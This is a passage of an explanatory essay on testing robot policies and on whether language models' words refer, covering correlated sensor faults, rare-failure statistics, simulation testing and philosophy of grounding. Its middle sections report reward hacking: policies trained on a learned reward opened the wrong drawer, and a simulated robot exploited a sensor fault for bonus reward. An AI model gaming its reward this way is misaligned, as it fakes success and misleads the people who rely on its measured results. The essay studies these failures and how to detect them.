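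Shared faults greatly reduce the value of extra sensors. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in a million. But if careless washing disables both on one flight in 10,000, the rate of double failure is about 100 times higher. Adding a third sensor won't help much if the same washing can disable it too.

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to share a fault. A second wheel counter on the cart would repeat the error caused by the larger wheels, and both counters would read zero if the brakes locked the wheels while the cart was still sliding. A camera that tracks the floor would avoid both problems, but it might fail on a shiny wet floor. Someone still has to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree.

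### Opening the wrong drawer

The faults described so far would have occurred whatever the software's objective. Training a policy to produce a good reading adds another risk, because the policy may learn to change the reading without achieving the result that the reading is meant to indicate.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a network that uses eight images from a robot's attempt at a task to estimate the probability that the attempt succeeded. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt when the estimate passes 60 per cent. On one set of attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, this rule reported success for 73 per cent of the real successes and for 89 per cent of the failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

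They trained policies in simulation with different rewards, then ran them on a real robot arm for 120 attempts per reward:

| Reward | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record of the task | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

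On the real robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as policies trained on the simulator's record. The size of the increase is uncertain, but the low end of its 95 per cent interval is about 4 percentage points.

Robometer didn't prefer the wrong drawer on average. Before training, it gave attempts that opened the right drawer an average score of 0.64 and those that opened the wrong one 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining attempts, most of which made little progress. In the simplest theory of this kind of training, the share of each type of attempt is multiplied by

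e^(r/β)

where r is its score and β sets how strongly training resists change, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. With β = 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the multipliers are about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. Successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, close to the measured results. An error becomes more common if it scores better than the behaviour it replaces, even when it scores worse than success.

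An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, it did so only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up just 17 per cent of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

The camera worked properly here, and its images showed which drawer had opened, whereas the picture of the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object was ambiguous. A policy can also interfere with the sensor. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot with a fault modelled on motion-sensor failures in real legged robots. When the robot moved fast enough and hit the ground hard enough, the fault added a large bonus to its reward. A policy trained with the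 bonus did worse at the intended task than one trained without it.

The usual advice is to measure the result in a way that training doesn't reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that mentions robots triggering a sensor without completing the task, recommends recording real task results separately from the reward. For the cabinet, engineers could put a position sensor on each drawer. But a sensor on the middle drawer alone would have shown success rising from 17 to 27 per cent, and the team might have been satisfied with that. To measure how often the robot opens the wrong drawer, engineers first have to think of that error. The separate measurement also stops being independent if the team trains on it or uses it to choose the best of hundreds of policies.

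Luo and colleagues suggest looking for the problem before training. They run the original policy a few hundred times, have people label the failures, and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. In all nine of their studies, this check correctly predicted whether wrong-object errors would increase, though they made two of the predictions afterwards. They also corrected Robometer's reward by moving the other drawers back to their original positions in the simulator and scoring the new images. Policies trained with the corrected reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of real attempts. The correction works only where software can move the drawers back and redraw the scene, so it can't be used for training on a real robot.

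### How many successes rule out a rare failure?

Even perfect sensors cover only the trials that somebody runs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 20 trials out of 20. If it fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

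A policy that fails 13.9 per cent of the time will still succeed in all 20 trials of a test about once in every 20 tests.

When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three* and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a more general formula for other confidence levels, and at 99 per cent the number rises to about 46,000. If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 trials for 95 per cent confidence.

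A test of this size is possible for some tasks. At 90 seconds each, 30,000 trials would take one robot 750 hours, but a fleet of 96 could finish in about eight, not counting resets. The team would have to repeat the test after any change that might affect the failure rate, including more training. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high, since ten carts that each brake 300 times a day would have about two failures a week between them.

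The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the floor is wet for 1 per cent of stops, 30,000 representative trials include only 300 wet ones. Even if none of those fail, the failure rate on a wet floor could still be 1 per cent.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a trial finds no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. If a detector catches only a fraction c of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(cn). Robometer's detector missed 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures, so c would be 0.11, and showing that such failures happen less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 270,000 attempts. For harm that appears only after the trial ends, c is 0. A week of trials won't show that a gripper's pads wear smooth after a year, however many robots take part.

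### Failures too dangerous to test

Most of the evidence about harm to people has to come from simulation and records of unintended events. A team can let a cart hit a foam wall 30,000 times, but it can't put people in front of a cart to find out how often the cart fails to stop, or crash airliners to measure the effect of a bad sensor.

Simulation lets engineers create the dangerous situation whenever they like. Boeing and the FAA tested the revised MCAS in simulators by feeding it false angle-of-attack readings, and airline pilots took part in evaluations of how crews handled failures. This makes rare failures much easier to study, because every simulated flight can begin with the fault. Suppose records of 30,000 flights contain no case of a certain sensor fault, and crews land safely in all 300 simulated flights with that fault. The fault then occurs on at most about 1 flight in 10,000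 and leads to a crash at most about 1 time in 100, which makes one crash in a million flights. Showing this directly would take about 3 million flights without a crash. (The confidence is somewhat lower than 95 per cent, because either limit could be wrong.)

The estimate assumes that crews in a simulator behave like crews on a routine flight, but pilots who volunteer for a test may be readier for trouble. A simulator also tests only the faults that someone chooses to include. After the two crashes, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the tail control not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

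Records include faults nobody thought of, but they accumulate only after people have been harmed, and many harms go unreported. Drug regulators rely on reports from doctors and patients to find side effects that trials missed, but their guidance advises against using the reporting rate to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Accident records can also mislead in the same way as the gripper log, for instance if managers send the most cautious carts to the busiest aisles.

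Engineers can still measure the harmless parts of a dangerous event. The FAA wanted to know whether pilots could turn the 737 MAX's trim wheel by hand at high speed. Boeing calculated the necessary force with a simulator, checked the simulator's predictions in test flights, and used a mock-up of the wheel on the ground to measure how hard pilots could push. Similarly, the warehouse can measure the cart's braking on a wet floor in an empty aisle and simulate only the person who steps out.

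## Does contact with the world give a model's words their meaning?

Engineers can check whether 0.6 is the right friction value by measuring how the cart brakes in an empty aisle. That measurement doesn't explain what makes 0.6 a value for that floor and not just a number in the computer's memory. It is a value for that floor because an engineer decided what the number would stand for. Nobody decided this for the billions of numbers inside a language model. The model learned the word "floor" from many thousands of uses in its training text, without contact with any floor, and philosophers disagree about whether the word is about floors when the model produces it.

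### A dictionary and a robot

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner could memorise the whole book without finding out which word means "horse". Harnad thought the AI programs of the time were in the same position, because they handled symbols only by their shapes. Any meaning in their output came from the people reading it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use Harnad's term *intrinsic* for meaning that doesn't depend on a reader.

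Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system would keep copies of the patterns that objects make on its sensors, and learn which features of those patterns distinguish horses from everything else. It could then attach the word "horse" to whatever had those features. It could learn other words from descriptions. For example, somebody who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra they meet. So Harnad required contact with only enough things for a speaker to learn the other words this way.

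The philosopher John Searle had rejected a similar solution ten years earlier. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook. His answers are convincing, but he understands none of them. Some critics argued that the computer would understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, which became known as the *robot reply*. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more characters.

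This answer depends on what the man understands, but he is only one part of the robot. A nerve cell in a brain doesn't understand "horse" either. Reference is different from understanding, so some state of the robot might be about horses even if nobody inside knows it. But Searle did find a weak point in Harnad's solution, because a camera only supplies more signals, and something still has to make those signals refer to the horse.

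### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem for language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, sending each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages mention, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they conclude that a system trained only on *form*, the words themselves, can't learn meaning.

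They also predicted that the octopus would fail if one of the castaways asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models have undermined this prediction, because the models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the substitution.

That change makes it clearer that the argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Anyone can test instructions for a catapult by building one. However good the instructions were, they would not refute the claim about meaning, because the definition requires an intention to communicate and the octopus, as Bender and Koller describe it, has none about coconuts. Someone who thinks words can refer without such an intention has no reason to accept the conclusion.

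The octopus is also indirectly connected to the islands. The castaways telegraph about coconuts because there are coconuts on their islands. If a storm destroyed the palms, the messages would change, and so would the patterns the octopus could find in them.

### Text about cats comes from cats

People write that cats purr because cats purr, so cats are among the causes of text about cats. Some philosophers think reference requires little more than a causal chain of this kind. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that a name refers through a chain of speakers leading back to the thing named, rather than through what the speaker knows about it. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still refer to Feynman. Someone who thinks Einstein invented the atomic bomb is wrong about Einstein, which is possible only if the name refers to him.

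Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this tradition to language models in 2024 and concluded that there is good reason to think models' words can refer. On this view, whether a word refers depends on its history, and a model gets its words from people who were using them to refer.

However, Kripke's account may exclude models, because it requires each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. If a language model has no intentions, it may not be able to continue an old one. Dropping the requirement could make the account too broad, since cats are among the causes of the ink patterns on a photocopy of a page about cats, but hardly anyone would say that the copier refers to cats.

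### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to identify what a system needs besides a causal chain. They start by rejecting Harnad's solution, for much the same reason that Searle's example suggests. Connecting the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs.

The first version of their paper illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Sensorigraph, which records sensory experience. A model trained on its recordings would have all the sensory detail that a language model lacks, but it would be learning patterns in recordings, much as a language model learns patterns in text. If it is puzzling how vectors learned from text can refer to things outside the text, it is just as puzzling how these vectors can refer to things outside the recordings. The model would have *sensorimotor* grounding,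 a link between its words and sensory representations, but that alone wouldn't give it *referential* grounding, a link between its words and things in the world, such as dogs.

Their own solution comes from theories of how states of the brain can be about things. It has two conditions:

- **Information.** The state has to carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system has to use that information.
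- **History.** Evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information.

The history condition makes error possible by giving a thing a function it can fail to perform. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, because it has no function of indicating it. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping has failed. Similarly, certain cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

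A language model can satisfy the information condition through the people who wrote its training text. This link is indirect, but so are many of the links between people's words and the things they describe. For example, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their statements about it still refer to it.

The history condition is harder to meet. Training to predict the next word rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human preferences can meet the condition. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose only by accuracy. They prefer an answer that gives the boiling point of water on top of Everest as about 70°C to one that gives it as 100°C. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model produce true answers, and it does so because those states carry information about the world.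 When the model later gives a false answer, it has failed at something it was trained to do, as the edge detectors fail in the illusion.

Learning to predict text may sometimes be enough to give a model's words meaning. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, and changing those states changes the moves it predicts.

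On this account, a body and a camera are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. SayCan, a 2022 system, used a language model to break a spoken request into steps a robot could carry out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot added nothing to what the model's words refer to. In their 2026 blog post about the paper, they contrast SayCan with vision-language-action models such as Physical Intelligence's. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully, which is the kind of history the account requires.

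### How good do the judges have to be?

The argument from human feedback assumes that judges reward truth, but real judges reward what looks true to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account can allow for a good deal of error, since an animal's predator detector may give mostly false alarms and still have the function of detecting predators. But the account requires that training kept a state because it was sometimes right. People watching the simulated hand approved both when it grasped the ball and when it only seemed to. A state that training kept because of their approval would have the function of signalling that something *looks* like a grasp.

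If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the two meanings of "grounding" affect each other, because the quality of the checks during training helps determine what a model's states are about. The judges still don't need their own sensors for every fact, because they can look some facts up, such as the boiling point of water.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on their post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers choose the settings of a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a fixed temperature, because those settings guide successful behaviour. He asks how this case differs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has states about temperature, since they say that reference doesn't require understanding, a mind or consciousness. But then a language model's words could refer even if the model lacked everything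 Searle thought was missing from the room. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

### Could something think without senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) defends the possibility of *pure thinkers*, beings that can think but have never been able to sense anything. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) suggests that an AI system of this kind could reason about mathematics, its own existence and perhaps the world.

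Mathematics is the easiest case for meaning without contact with the world, because nobody has to see or touch anything to work out that there is no largest prime number. Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker's thoughts could get their content from the inferences that connect them, and that this content could be true or false. He contrasts this with a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in which concepts get a kind of meaning without reference from their roles in reasoning.

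It is harder to see how inference alone could connect words to physical things. Suppose a thinker knows only that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that turning clockwise leads from north to east to south to west. All these statements stay true if "north" means east, "east" means south, "south" means west and "west" means north. Two other rotations also work, so three wrong interpretations fit the statements as well as the right one does. Adding more statements, such as "the sun rises in the east", helps only if something determines what "sun" refers to. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a match in structure can contribute to reference but can't establish it without causal and historical links.

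Language models are linked to things outside them through their training text, and Chalmers says one could count this as a sort of grounding. If his pure thinkers, which have no senses, are possible, then a lack of senses doesn't prove that a model can't think, though the model may be unable to think for other reasons. Chalmers acknowledges that some philosophers will reject this conclusion. A strong externalist, who thinks all content depends on links to things outside the thinker, may deny that a being without such links could think at all.

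### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they depend on text whose content has already been grounded by people in contact with the world.

Their paper compares two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. The person also has a direct link to the world through experience, and the model doesn't. Let P_human be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from the texts, and P_AI the set of claims that a person would read in the model's output. The model's answer is *sound* if

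P_AI ⊆ P_human

which means that the person could have drawn every one of the model's claims from the texts. Any claim outside that set is a hallucination.

An answer can be sound without being true. Suppose the maintenance records give μ for the warehouse floor as 0.6, but someone has just mopped and the real value is 0.4. A model that answers 0.6 is sound but wrong, while one that answers 0.4 by a lucky guess is hallucinating even though it is right. Floridi and colleagues allow for both cases. Their test measures agreement with what people could know from the records, so it can't replace the rangefinder, which can show that the records are out of date.

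Floridi and colleagues' conclusion depends on the premise that solving the problem requires unmediated access to the world. The uranium example seems to count against this premise, because people refer to many things they know about only from others. Floridi and colleagues could reply, as Harnad might, that those people have handled other metals and lifted other heavy things, while a model has no first-hand contact to build on. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this total dependence on others makes models substantially different from living creatures, but they don't think it prevents reference.

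This dispute is partly about what counts as a solution. In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi proposed that a system solves the problem only if nobody builds meanings into it or supplies them from outside. Training on human preferences would fail that test, since the judges supply the verdicts. Much real-world robot training would probably fail it too. The espresso-making robot practised with real cups and coffee, but a person marked each attempt as a success or failure.

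Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues treat acting on the world as more important than independence from people. Their 2024 paper *Generating Meaning* draws on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction fails, an animal can revise it or act to make it come true. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can change the expectation or put on a coat. Animals have to control their surroundings to stay alive, so they constantly test their predictions by acting. Generative AI learns passively, and Pezzulo and colleagues argue that it therefore lacks something essential to genuine understanding.

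Pezzulo and colleagues' position is the closest of these to the case for real trials. The gripper log supports part of it, since a model trained only on observations can confuse a cause with a coincidence. But a model that wrongly expects hard grips to drop more parcels is still making a mistake about grips, so the mistake alone doesn't show that its words lack meaning. Pezzulo and colleagues can draw that conclusion only if they also assume that understanding a thing consists largely in knowing what would happen if one acted on it. That assumption is plausible for "cup", but much less so for "quark" or "last Tuesday".

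### A robot that learned only in simulation

Suppose a gripper trains entirely in a simulator, and one of its internal states comes to signal that a parcel is starting to slip. Engineers then install it in a warehouse, where real slips activate the same state. None of these accounts was designed mainly for this case, so applying them to it is partly guesswork.

Searle would see no difference between the two settings, because both supply only more symbols. Harnad would probably say that the state was about nothing physical during training, but could become grounded once real sensors let it pick out real slips. Philosophers who trace reference to causes could compare the state to Hilary Putnam's brain in a vat, which receives all its experiences from a computer. Putnam argued that the brain's word "tree" wouldn't refer to real trees. By the same reasoning, the gripper's state was originally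 about simulated slips. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that virtual objects are real digital objects, so he could accept that the state referred to something all along.

In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière judged that an agent trained in a virtual world can refer. Their history condition makes it less clear whether the gripper's state is about real slips, because training kept that state for its success with simulated slips. But engineers also choose which policies to keep. Hwangbo's team, for example, abandoned two simulators because the policies trained in them made the real robot fall. If the warehouse engineers test several policies on real parcels and install the best, real slips are part of the reason the state survived.

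Floridi and colleagues would presumably count the simulator as additional human-made content, since people chose its equations and friction values. Pezzulo and colleagues could accept that the gripper learned by intervention, but it has no life to sustain. The same would be true of a gripper that had practised in the warehouse.

### Referring to something and being right about it

A model's words can refer to something even when what the model says about it is false. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a chatbot trained for accuracy can make a statement about the friction of the warehouse floor that is false because somebody mopped after the records were written. The history that made its words refer to floors doesn't include the mopping. Likewise, on Kripke's account, a speaker can refer to something while being wrong about nearly everything to do with it.

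Sensors can also correct a model while people still dispute what its parts refer to. Joint readings improved the simulator for the ANYmal robot, although nobody had decided whether any number inside the simulator's network referred to friction. Similarly, astronomers' observations counted against the existence of the planet Vulcan, although on most views the name "Vulcan" referred to nothing.

Testing the output still requires a standard for success, but a person's reading of the output can supply it. A castaway who follows the octopus's instructions and sees the catapult collapse learns that the instructions, as the castaway understood them, don't work. Neither a collapse nor a working catapult is evidence about whether the octopus meant anything by the instructions.
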